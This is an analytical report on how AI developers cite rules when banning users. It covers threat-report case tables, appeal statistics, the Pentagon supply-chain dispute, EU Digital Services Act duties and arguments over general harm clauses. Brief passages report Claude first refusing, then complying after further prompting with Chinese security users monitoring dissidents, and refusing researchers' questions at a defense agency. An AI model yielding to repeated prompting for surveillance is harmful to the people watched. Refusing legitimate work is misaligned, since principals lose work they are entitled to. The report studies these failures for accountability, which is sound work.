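| Anthropic, Chinese monitoring operations (GTG-14020 to 14022) | January to July 2026 | The same (B) | Yes, tracking without consent | Analysis of collected data named November 2026 |
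| Anthropic, torpedo defense system (GTG-17001) | By August 2026 | Weapons design and region rule (A) | Yes, since September 2023 | Fire control software named November 2026 |
| Anthropic, three other weapons software cases | By August 2026 | Developing weapons software (B) | Yes, since September 2023 | Targeting software named November 2026 |
| Anthropic, dual-use purchases (GTG-27006) | By August 2026 | Region rule, with no clause of the Usage Policy (A, access rule) | Only for the deception of suppliers and possible illegality | Export controls named, but only for weapons |
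| Anthropic, directed-energy research (GTG-17003) | By August 2026 | Violation of "our policies" (C) | None on an ordinary reading | None that fits |
| Google, distillation | Reported February 2026 | Terms of service and intellectual property (B) | Yes, in the terms of service | Not established |
| Anthropic, distillation by seven companies | February to August 2026 | Illicit distillation or unauthorized use (B) | Yes, since September 2023 | "Model distillation" named by November 2026 |

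On the published facts, none of these bans depended on a general harm clause. Anthropic's policy did not contain one, and OpenAI had a more specific rule for the monitoring tools. The least clear cases are the ChatGPT user who wanted news summaries and the Claude user who compiled reports on directed-energy weapons. Access rules would justify both bans if both users were in China, and Anthropic concluded that the Claude user was.

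Without those rules, OpenAI would have had to rely on its unclear national security policies or its discretion. Anthropic could not have cited a breach, and could only have used its right to end a business customer's contract for convenience. Anthropic's November 2026 policy states that its prohibitions "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". If a Canadian analyst compiled the same reports for an arms manufacturer, Anthropic could not treat the employer's business as a violation in itself.

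## Were like cases treated alike?

If two people run the same romance scam with the same chatbot, one in Canada and one in Cambodia, the developer may treat them alike in some respects but not in others.

Consistency of grounds means the developer cites the same rule for the same conduct. Consistency of outcome means both scammers lose their accounts. Consistency across users means the developer's response depends on what the scammers did, not who they are.

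If a developer bans two similar scammers but cites its fraud rule for one and its region rule for the other, it reaches the same outcome on different grounds. If it always cites the fraud rule but bans only half of the scammers, chosen by lottery, its grounds are consistent even though similar users get different outcomes. The lottery would still be consistent across users, because every scammer would face the same risk of a ban. A developer that banned every private scammer but spared those who worked for a friendly government would not be consistent across users.

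Some facts about a user matter. For example, a security tester differs from an intruder in having the owner's permission. It is hard to say whether a government's legal authority works like that permission.

### The same ground for the same conduct

The table counts cases reported since February 2025 by citation grade, from A for a named rule to D for no stated ground. It includes the four hacking groups described earlier from Anthropic's September 2026 report and all ten of that report's surveillance cases, because the chapter's introduction covers all ten. It leaves out the 832 accounts in Anthropic's cyber study and the distillation campaigns, where one sentence covers many bans.

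| Company and kind of misuse | Cases | A (usage rule) | A (access rule only) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, influence operations | 15 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, scams and fake job applicants | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, hacking | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, surveillance | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **OpenAI, total** | **28** | **7** | **0** | **17** | **0** | **4** |
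| Anthropic, influence operations | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, surveillance | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, weapons | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, biology | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, scams | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, hacking | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Anthropic, total** | **36** | **3** | **4** | **23** | **1** | **5** |

The two companies named a rule about equally often, OpenAI in 7 of 28 cases and Anthropic in 7 of 36. Whether they named one depended much more on the kind of misuse than on the company. They named a rule in 7 of the 9 scam cases and in none of the 24 influence cases.

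Google and Microsoft published too few gradable cases to include, but each cited its policies or terms in some cases and no rule in others.

Anthropic's September report names a rule in two of its ten surveillance cases and in none of its nine influence cases. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because two citations placed at random among the 19 cases would both fall in the surveillance chapter about a quarter of the time. The chapter introductions differ more clearly, since the surveillance one names two prohibitions and the influence one only gives a definition.

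Anthropic cited its surveillance prohibition, including the part about dossiers, when it banned a commercial vendor for profiling people. It cited no rule in two cases of similar profiling, which it had placed in the influence chapter. In one, the network that Anthropic linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK scraped more than 500 social media channels, sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of them. In the other, the operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates kept files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on journalists.

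Anthropic's use of its Supported Regions Policy shows the same pattern. Three Iranian propaganda bodies used virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers to get around Anthropic's block on Iran. Anthropic described this evasion but cited the policy only against the Iranian surveillance units, which it covered in a different chapter.

The citations are probably uneven because different people drafted the chapters and followed different templates. Anthropic banned all of these users, so the uneven citations don't show that it decided the cases unevenly. But they make it harder for readers to learn what the rules cover. Someone who read only the influence chapter would not find out that compiling files on dissidents is a violation even without any propaganda.

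### When two companies meet the same user

Outcomes are easiest to compare when two developers deal with the same actor. OpenAI's tip about Kenya concerned "recidivist activity", which suggests that someone OpenAI had already removed had come back. Anthropic did its own investigation before removing the account and the organization behind it. The commercial network in Anthropic's first threat report also lost access to both companies' models.

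Microsoft and OpenAI shared information about five state hacking groups in 2024. Both companies cut the groups off but gave different reasons. The difference isn't necessarily a fault, because each company can only enforce its own policies.

Tips also come from outside the industry. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to the person who wrote for a radio station in the Central African Republic. It also helped confirm who was involved.

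Sharing tips makes outcomes more alike, because a banned operator can't simply switch to a competitor's model. It also makes the published agreement between companies weaker evidence of consistency, because the public hears about a tip only when it leads to a ban. If a third company had received the same warning about Kenya and decided the tweets broke none of its rules, no threat report would have mentioned it. A mistaken tip could also make an innocent user lose several accounts at once, so it matters that Anthropic investigated for itself.

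Companies can also differ in which requests their models refuse, before anyone is banned. A virologist using the platform in Anthropic's first biology case could get help from a competitor's model that Claude would have refused to give. Anthropic informed the affected AI companies, but what they did with the information is not public.

Even a single model can treat similar cases differently. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" against Chinese security bodies that were monitoring dissidents. Claude at first refused one user's request but complied after further prompting. It complied with another user's requests over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic eventually banned both users, but its investigators can correct the model's inconsistency only for accounts that come to their attention.

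Threat reports also leave out milder penalties, such as warnings and suspensions. A marketing agency that wrote only fake praise for shops might have received one of these, or no penalty, and its case would not appear in a report about notable threats.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes enforcement totals every six months on its Transparency Hub. In the most recent edition, from July 2026, it counted 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of the year. That is nearly eight times the total for the previous half-year, which it published in January 2026. The two earlier totals come from the February and August 2025 editions. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded figures.

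| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned people faster, or its reviewers may have become more generous. The mix of banned users may also have changed. The totals fit all three explanations.

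Anthropic reversed about 0.4% of the bans it imposed in the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't establish the overall error rate, because most banned users never appealed. Some of them were presumably guilty. The operators of a distillation campaign who lose thousands of fake accounts, for example, have little reason to appeal each ban. Others may have been innocent but gave up or didn't know they could appeal.

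Anthropic's description of these bans has also changed. In 2025 the page mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy. Since January 2026 it has also listed violations of the terms of service and the region policy, which Anthropic extended in September 2025. The 11.4 million may therefore include many people banned only because of their location. Anthropic does not break the total down by rule or by country, so no one can use the figures to check whether it treats like cases alike. A breakdown could show, for example, that it reversed a fifth of the contested bans for spam but hardly any for hacking, which would suggest that its staff read the spam rule too broadly.

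For comparison, users of social media and other online platforms contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures in the first two years of the European Union's Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). The comparison is loose because those decisions include deleting a post or showing it to fewer people, which a company may reverse more readily than a ban. Anthropic's lower rate could mean that its bans are more accurate or that its reviewers are harder to persuade.

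OpenAI publishes less about bans in general. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child safety reports and 620 government requests for account information other than conversation content, all from the first half of 2026, but gives no total for bans or appeals.

European law requires more detail. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company classifies its actions by the type of illegal content or breach of its terms, how it detected the problem and the restriction it imposed. This is closer to a breakdown by rule than Anthropic's half-yearly totals are. But OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and may count several actions against one piece of content, so the number of actions doesn't show how many people were banned. The data also cover only users in the EU, so they would leave out a scam center in Cambodia and nearly all the Chinese,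 Russian and Iranian operators in the threat reports.

### What governments may do

Anthropic's policy lets it tailor its restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal powers if it considers the safeguards adequate. In June 2024 the company announced that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. Its restrictions on disinformation, weapons design, censorship and malicious hacking still applied to them.

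Anthropic later banned a Chinese user who gathered public information about a foreign directed-energy weapon and wrote briefings on it for senior officials. This is foreign intelligence analysis, and an American analyst could use Claude to do much the same work for an approved agency. Anthropic would treat the two analysts differently because of whom they work for.

The best argument for the difference is that an approved agency answers to courts and a legislature, so its legal authority resembles the permission a security tester gets from a network's owner. This argument is reasonable for reading about weapons but weaker for surveillance, because the people being watched haven't given permission, and a government's authority over its own citizens doesn't let it consent for foreigners. Mali's intelligence service also has legal powers, yet Anthropic banned the consultant who built its phone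 interception system. Anthropic could answer that the consultant had removed a safeguard required by Malian law, but that would justify an exception based on how well a customer is supervised, not on which country it belongs to.

OpenAI now requires approval for national security and law enforcement work, so the same project can break the rules for one agency and be permitted for another. Outsiders would need to know which governments OpenAI had turned down, and why, to check whether it applies one standard.

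Microsoft has withdrawn services from a government customer over surveillance. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partners, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and applies that principle in every country.

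No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former Microsoft employees, welcomed the decision but objected that the company had cut off only a small part of what it sold to the Israeli military. Microsoft could reply that it had stopped the use that broke its rules and had no reason to stop the rest. But developers have been less selective with other users. Anthropic banned all nine accounts it linked to a Russian drone team, although eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

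Microsoft relied on journalists and its own business records to learn of the problem. Smith said the company had not looked at what the unit stored, out of respect for the customer's privacy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's investigators, however, can read a suspect's conversations with the model. A company could apply the same surveillance rule to customers whose content it reads and customers whose content it doesn't, and still catch the first group far more often.

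### Anthropic's dispute with the US defense department

The clearest case of a developer holding a friendly government to its rules is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which ended in court. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The military was already using Claude on classified systems. In March the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

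Anthropic was consistent across users on autonomous weapons. It banned the Russian drone team and also refused to lift its limits on such weapons for the Pentagon. The Pentagon may have had more freedom than other users on other subjects. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes the disputed terms as "certain limited contractual guardrails", which suggests that Anthropic had kept only a few of its restrictions for this customer. The Pentagon could also negotiate the rules before it used the model, while the users in the threat reports lost their accounts.

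The department argued that a supplier with such limits could endanger a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarizes the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the department that an operation it was considering would violate the terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic replied that Congress had aimed the law at hostile foreign suppliers, and that the department was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety.

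The courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation under one of the laws was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority traced the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and found no link to its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the majority also held that a supplier's restrictions on how the government uses its models can count as a supply chain risk even without hostile intent. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the request on November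 18, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

If the ruling stands, equal treatment could become expensive. A romance scammer who loses an account can do little to the developer, but a government can stop its contractors from buying the developer's products. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. Another company in its position might instead write an exception for the government into the contract. The government would then break no rule, so a comparison of the company's bans with its rules would find no inconsistency.

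### Why so many cases come from China, Russia and Iran

Anthropic's September report describes 25 cases in its chapters on influence operations, surveillance and weapons. Anthropic linked 16 of them to Chinese, Russian or Iranian institutions or to users in those countries, not counting the exiled Iranian opposition. Those 16 include three of the nine influence cases and 13 of the 16 surveillance and weapons cases.

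Part of the explanation is surely that these governments and their contractors misuse AI. The Iranian surveillance units are not in the report merely through an accident of detection. Anthropic also notes that in nearly every surveillance case, the targets were groups the same governments had long pursued.

But the rules affect what counts as misuse. Anyone can run fake accounts to help a local politician, and the influence cases come from countries as different as Kenya, France and Bangladesh. Surveillance systems and weapons are built mostly by states. An approved agency that uses Claude to analyze foreign intelligence under one of Anthropic's exceptions breaks no rule, so it can't become a case. But users in an excluded country break the region rule as soon as they connect, as the scientists in the biology chapter did.

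Detection probably matters too. In a report under European law, OpenAI said it assigns investigators to watch particular services for particular kinds of harm, such as scams. People who look for one kind of misuse will find more of it. Anthropic builds new detection tools from the habits of users it has already banned, which should make it better at finding similar users than different ones. Some operators also made detection easier. The Iranian propagandists, for example, hid their location but repeatedly told Claude which institution they worked for.

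The companies then choose what to publish. OpenAI opened its June 2026 report by saying that its mission requires it to disrupt attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to misuse AI. Even a serious covert campaign by a democratic government would fit that purpose badly. Still, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes only cases that suit American foreign policy. OpenAI has exposed a commercial operation from Israel and one that praised the president of the Philippines, an American ally. Anthropic named officials of the United Arab Emirates and a surveillance vendor with Israeli connections.

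None of the 25 cases traces to an American institution. American agencies and companies may behave better, have exceptions or attract less scrutiny. Or Anthropic may have banned some of them but published other cases. Figures on bans by country, with bans based only on location listed separately, would help narrow down the explanations.

Even those figures could mislead if a company detects misuse more easily in some countries. Suppose Iran and Canada had the same number of Claude users, and one in a thousand in each country was compiling files on dissidents. If Anthropic noticed half of these users in Iran because their hidden connections drew attention, but only a tenth of those in Canada, it would ban five Iranians for every Canadian, although the misuse was the same in both countries.

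## Arguments for and against enforcing a general clause

The man described earlier sends 400 letters a week, which hold up other people's housing benefits. People who favor general harm clauses tend to think of the families affected, and such a clause would let a developer close his account right away. People who oppose these clauses tend to think of the man, because nobody told him that polite, lawful letters could get his account closed, and he might fairly ask which rule forbids them.

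### The argument for a general clause

1. People find new ways to cause harm with AI models before developers write rules against them.
2. Any list of prohibited uses therefore leaves out some serious harms.
3. A developer that finds someone causing such a harm should stop them at once.
4. So a usage policy needs a general harm clause.

OpenAI seems to accept that new kinds of misuse appear faster than rules can be written for them. In its European transparency report for 2024, OpenAI admitted that it could not predict every abusive use, in almost the same words as Lunar AI's adaptation of its policy.

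One argument against enforcing a general clause is that existing rules covered nearly all the misuse in the published cases. But unlisted harms could be more common than those cases suggest, because a company that finds a harm outside its rules and doesn't ban the user has no ban to report.

There is better evidence that lists of prohibited uses have gaps. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compared 30 developers' policies in early 2024 and found 127 different restrictions. Anthropic had the most, with 69. Only seven developers explicitly prohibited weapons content, seven prohibited surveillance, and four prohibited content that promotes eating disorders.

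These were familiar dangers in 2024, so developers probably left some of the gaps on purpose. Nine startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, restricted political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, while Google, Meta and Amazon did not. A campaign manager who read Google's policy could reasonably conclude that Google allowed her work. If Google then banned her under a general clause, it would be reversing its decision. The argument from gaps therefore applies only to harms that the developer failed to consider.

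Opponents reply that other rules already fill most gaps. All 30 policies prohibit unlawful content, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* counts this among the "catch-all prohibitions" that let a policy cover risks it does not list. A ban on illegal content also changes with the law, so developers do not need to amend it. Access rules and broad readings of named prohibitions cover many of the remaining cases.

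But none of this helps when a verified user in a supported country causes harm lawfully, unless the investigator stretches a rule to cover it. If a developer bans the letter writer for "spam", he doesn't learn why his letters were a problem, and a charity that organizes a letter-writing campaign can't tell whether it could be banned too. Under a general clause, the developer would at least have to state its real objection.

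A more practical objection to the demand to act at once is that a developer can amend its list instead. Anthropic's latest revision took effect five weeks after the company announced it, and the man could send another 2,000 letters in that time. A developer could give less notice of an urgent rule, but a rule that takes effect on the day it is announced gives users hardly more warning than a general clause.

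Developers can also warn the user or limit how much they can generate, which may be enough for a harm that builds up over weeks. Immediate bans are easiest to defend when someone's life is in danger, but developers have already listed most of the ways they expect people to endanger lives. The general clause then covers grave harms that nobody thought of. That is a decent reason to have one, though it would justify using it only rarely.

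Even if all the premises are true, it follows only that a developer needs some power to act quickly. OpenAI's discretion clause gives the company that power without a general rule against harm, though a user appealing a ban can contest an accusation of harm more easily than a use of discretion.

### The argument against banning on the clause alone

1. A developer owes users notice of what it forbids before it bans them.
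2. A general harm clause gives them little notice.
3. It also lets the company decide case by case and explain nothing.
4. So a developer should not ban anyone under the clause alone.

Under this conclusion, a company could still cite a general clause alongside a named rule, but it should not issue a ban that depends on the general clause.

In American criminal law, notice is a constitutional right. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law that imposed at least 15 years in prison on people who illegally possessed a gun and had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offenses. The law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies, and its residual clause added any other crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for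 possessing a short-barreled shotgun, and the courts had to decide whether possession alone was a violent felony.

The Supreme Court struck down the residual clause as too vague because it denied defendants fair notice and invited judges to enforce it arbitrarily. Judges had to imagine how people ordinarily commit a given crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done, and the law didn't tell them how much risk was too much. The Court said it did not doubt that laws are constitutional when they apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to someone's actual conduct.

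That last point weakens Johnson as a precedent against general harm clauses, because a developer's investigators look at what the user actually did and can point to families who waited for their benefits. The reasoning in Johnson applies more strongly to wording like Microsoft's, which covers content that *can* inflict harm and does not specify how likely or serious the harm must be.

### Why a private company might owe notice

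An obvious reply to the premise about notice is that a usage policy is a private contract. The constitutional rule in Johnson restrains the government, losing an account is much less serious than 15 years in prison, and a company may generally choose its customers. A shopkeeper, for example, can ask a rude customer to leave without first posting rules about rudeness.

This reply is sound on constitutional law, but it overstates how voluntary the contract is. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* notes that corporate customers may be able to negotiate better terms, while individuals have to accept the policy as written. The terms are also the main basis for enforcement. OpenAI reported that all the content moderation it carried out in Europe on its own initiative between February and December 2024 was based on its terms rather than on the law.

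Scholars have made similar complaints about social media. Quintais, Appelman and Ó Fathaigh, in *Using Terms and Conditions to apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation*, describe moderation under large platforms' terms as "fundamentally broken" and stress how much power these companies have over public debate. Losing ChatGPT doesn't silence anyone the way losing a social media account can, since a banned user can still write and publish. But someone who has built a business on a model may lose more from a ban than from a modest fine, and the law would not allow a fine without notice.

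I think that users are owed some notice, though less than a criminal defendant is, and that the amount should depend on what they stand to lose.

### People who hide what they are doing

Defenders of general clauses can also reply that many banned users did not need a specific rule to warn them. The operator in Bangladesh who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" did not need a more detailed policy to realize that Anthropic would object. People who lie to the model about their purpose have usually guessed that it would refuse if they told the truth.

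However, concealment is imperfect evidence of a guilty conscience. A scientist doing harmless research may hide her location because the service excludes her country, and a dissident may hide his name from his own government.

A more serious difficulty is that named rules already cover most people who conceal their purpose. People who pose as reporters, girlfriends or job applicants all break rules against deception or fraud. A ban is most likely to depend on a general clause when the user is someone like the letter writer, who has hidden nothing. The reply gives no reason to think he knew he was unwelcome.

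### Reading the clause in the light of its examples

A general clause gives more notice if it comes with examples. Under the rule lawyers call *ejusdem generis* (Latin for "of the same kind"), general words that follow a list of specific things cover only things that resemble the items on the list.

McBoyle v. United States (1931) is a standard illustration. A federal law prohibited taking a stolen vehicle across state lines. It covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle had arranged for someone to fly a stolen airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. An airplane propels itself and doesn't run on rails, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It reasoned that the law's wording would make people think of vehicles that travel on land, and that a law should give fair warning in words that ordinary people understand.

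The principle supports a narrow reading of Google's rule, because "harmful" follows "sexually explicit, violent, hateful". It fits OpenAI's 2024 rule less well, because there the general words came before the examples. Still, a user could reasonably have taken the examples, such as weapons and the destruction of property, as a guide to what the rule covered. Letters that delay housing benefits resemble none of them, so on this reading the rule would not have applied to the man.

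The more closely the examples limit the general words, the better notice users have, but the fewer unexpected harms the clause can cover. A company could avoid this limit by writing "any other harm, whether or not it resembles these", but users could then no longer tell from the examples what else is banned.

Examples can also fail to clarify a general clause. Before Johnson, the Supreme Court tried to use the four kinds of crime listed in the gun law to limit its residual clause. In Begay v. United States (2008), it decided that drunk driving was too unlike them to count. Seven years later, in Johnson, it struck down the clause, partly because the listed crimes differed so much in how dangerous they were.

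### Whether companies would explain themselves

A general clause lets a company ban an account without giving reasons, but the company can still publish them. If it does, later users can learn from each ban what the clause prohibits, much as court decisions gradually give meaning to a vague law. This is probably the best reply to the argument against general clauses, but whether it succeeds depends on what companies publish.

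AI developers have so far published little about how they enforce their policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* cites disclosures that 14 developers made for the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies' transparency each year. Ten gave some general information about how they enforced their policies, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a justification. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

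The next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. The comparison is rough because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies, but most of the companies scored in both years did worse.

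Two of the 2025 indicators directly concern usage policies. One covers how a company enforces its policy, and the other covers how often. A company could describe its process and publish its totals without revealing how many bans rested on a general clause. An indicator for the grounds of enforcement would cover this missing information.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page, updated in May 2026, says that after an enforcement action the company "may notify you with details and reasons", so the explanation is optional.

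Banning users without explanation is a problem under named rules too, but it is worse under a general clause. Users banned under a list of rules can at least read the list and guess which one they broke, while users banned for "harm" have to guess what the company considers harmful, which may depend on its own interests. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* argues that developers decide what to prohibit largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks.

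### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

European law already applies some of these principles to private contracts. The Digital Services Act regulates online services that transmit, store or search for other people's information. Article 14 of the final text, published by the Council of the EU, requires them to state their restrictions on users' content in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". Services must also tell users about significant changes and enforce the restrictions objectively and proportionately, with regard for fundamental rights.

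A bare rule against "harm" is plain but ambiguous. Article 14 does not expressly forbid general clauses, and a regulator might accept one with good examples. The article also does not specify what happens to an unclear term. Freshfields, a law firm, suggests that the EU's directive on unfair contract terms may fill this gap. Under that directive, an unfair term does not bind a consumer.

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. When such a service suspends or terminates an account because the user's content was illegal or broke its terms, it must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". For a breach of terms, the statement must identify the contractual ground and explain why the content violated it. A company that relied on a general harm clause would therefore have to tell the user what the harm was. This requirement roughly corresponds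 to an A for citation, except that the company owes the explanation to the user and not to the public.

The duty has exceptions. A service doesn't have to give reasons if it has no contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material, which might include the Kenyan operator's fake tweets for shops. A ban based only on ownership or location also seems to fall outside Article 17 because it doesn't depend on the user's content, so a Chinese company's French subsidiary probably couldn't use the article to demand reasons for losing access to Claude.

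As of late 2026, the Act covers ChatGPT at least as a search engine. It is unclear whether OpenAI must give a statement of reasons to everyone it bans over a private conversation. On August 31, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature alone. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing risks to minors and elections.

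ChatGPT had general duties before that. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the Commission and OpenAI have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. The paper also notes that many conversations involve no web search, and leaves open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself.

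A search engine isn't necessarily a hosting service, so the designation alone doesn't make Article 17 apply. OpenAI's practice suggests a wider reading of the Act. Its report for 2025 covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI lets users challenge some decisions under a complaints procedure that the Act requires of online platforms. But a company may report more than the law requires, so this doesn't settle what OpenAI owes a banned user.

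Claude is further from the threshold for the strictest rules, which is 45 million European users. Anthropic said its numbers were "well below" that for the six months to October 2025. It published that statement under an article on online platforms and search engines, which suggests it accepts that the Act covers some of its services. If Claude also counts as a hosting service, Anthropic would have had to tell the French agency LKM which rule the agency had broken, even though the public account of the case includes none.

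### Stated reasons on social media

Social media is an example of companies having to give reasons for a very large number of decisions. Online platforms, the hosting services that make users' content public, must send their statements of reasons to a public EU database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analyzed 439 million of these statements from eight very large platforms, focusing on automated decisions and on where in Europe the decisions applied.

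It would be useful to know how often platforms rely on a general clause, but counting the entries they mark "other" could mislead. The standard template for the Act's yearly reports includes a keyword for "other" violations, and OpenAI adds a note to such entries to identify the kind of violation. An "other" entry may therefore involve a specific rule for which the template has no keyword, while an entry with a specific keyword may rest on a broad rule.

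Platforms also choose the labels themselves. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of platforms' filings, calls the moderation actions "self-reported" in its subtitle. Any database of AI bans would be self-reported too. Requiring reasons gives researchers something to check, but they would need access to some of the underlying cases to tell whether the reasons were accurate.

### Ban, explain, then write the rule

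A developer could use a general clause once for each new kind of harm. It would ban the user under the clause, publish its reason, and then add a rule that names the harm and applies to later users.

In the letters case, the developer would first check whether a named rule applies without stretching its wording. If none does, it would warn the man that his letters are delaying other people's benefits and that it considers this harmful. The warning gives him the notice he did not get from the policy. If he cuts back, the developer does not need to ban him. A developer would skip the warning only if waiting could put someone in serious danger.

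If he carries on, the developer closes his account, cites the general clause and gives him the facts: he sent about 400 requests a week to an office of three people, and continued for two weeks after the warning. He can then appeal on the substance, perhaps by arguing that two of the three employees were ill and the benefits would have been late anyway.

Next, the developer publishes a short report that doesn't name him. It explains that no named rule covered the conduct, so the developer banned him under the general clause. It describes the method only broadly, to avoid giving other people with grudges a plan to follow.

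Writing the rule is the hardest part. A rule such as "Do not send large numbers of requests to a public office" would also forbid the charity's campaign about the library. A better version might be "Do not use our services to send requests in volumes that you know are preventing a public office from serving other people." This rule would still let the charity's supporters each write once and let the man request the records he needs.

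Writing the rule also tests the original decision. If the developer cannot write one that covers the man and spares the customers it wants to keep, it may have banned him because it found him annoying, and it should restore his account. A developer might reasonably have three months to publish a rule before the ban lapses. Without a deadline, it could keep using the general clause for the same conduct indefinitely.

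The man is still worse off than later users, because he lost his account before the rule existed. The warning makes this fairer, and the developer could let him return if he agrees to follow the new rule once it is in force.

Rules written after a single bad case can also be too broad. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* gives examples of named rules that could block good work. Bans on drug-related content may hinder organizations that help drug users stay safer, and Meta's rule against using Llama 2 to operate heavy machinery could have covered robotics research. More rules also make a policy harder to remember, especially for people who use several companies' models. A developer would need to revise or merge its new rules periodically.

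The main weakness of this approach is that it relies on the company to admit that its list had a gap. Stretching a spam rule to cover the new misuse is easier and attracts less criticism, and outsiders would rarely notice. European researchers may get some help in detecting this from January 2027. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the new designation lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and whether its measures against them are adequate. Whether they could obtain records of account bans may depend on how far the designation extends beyond search.
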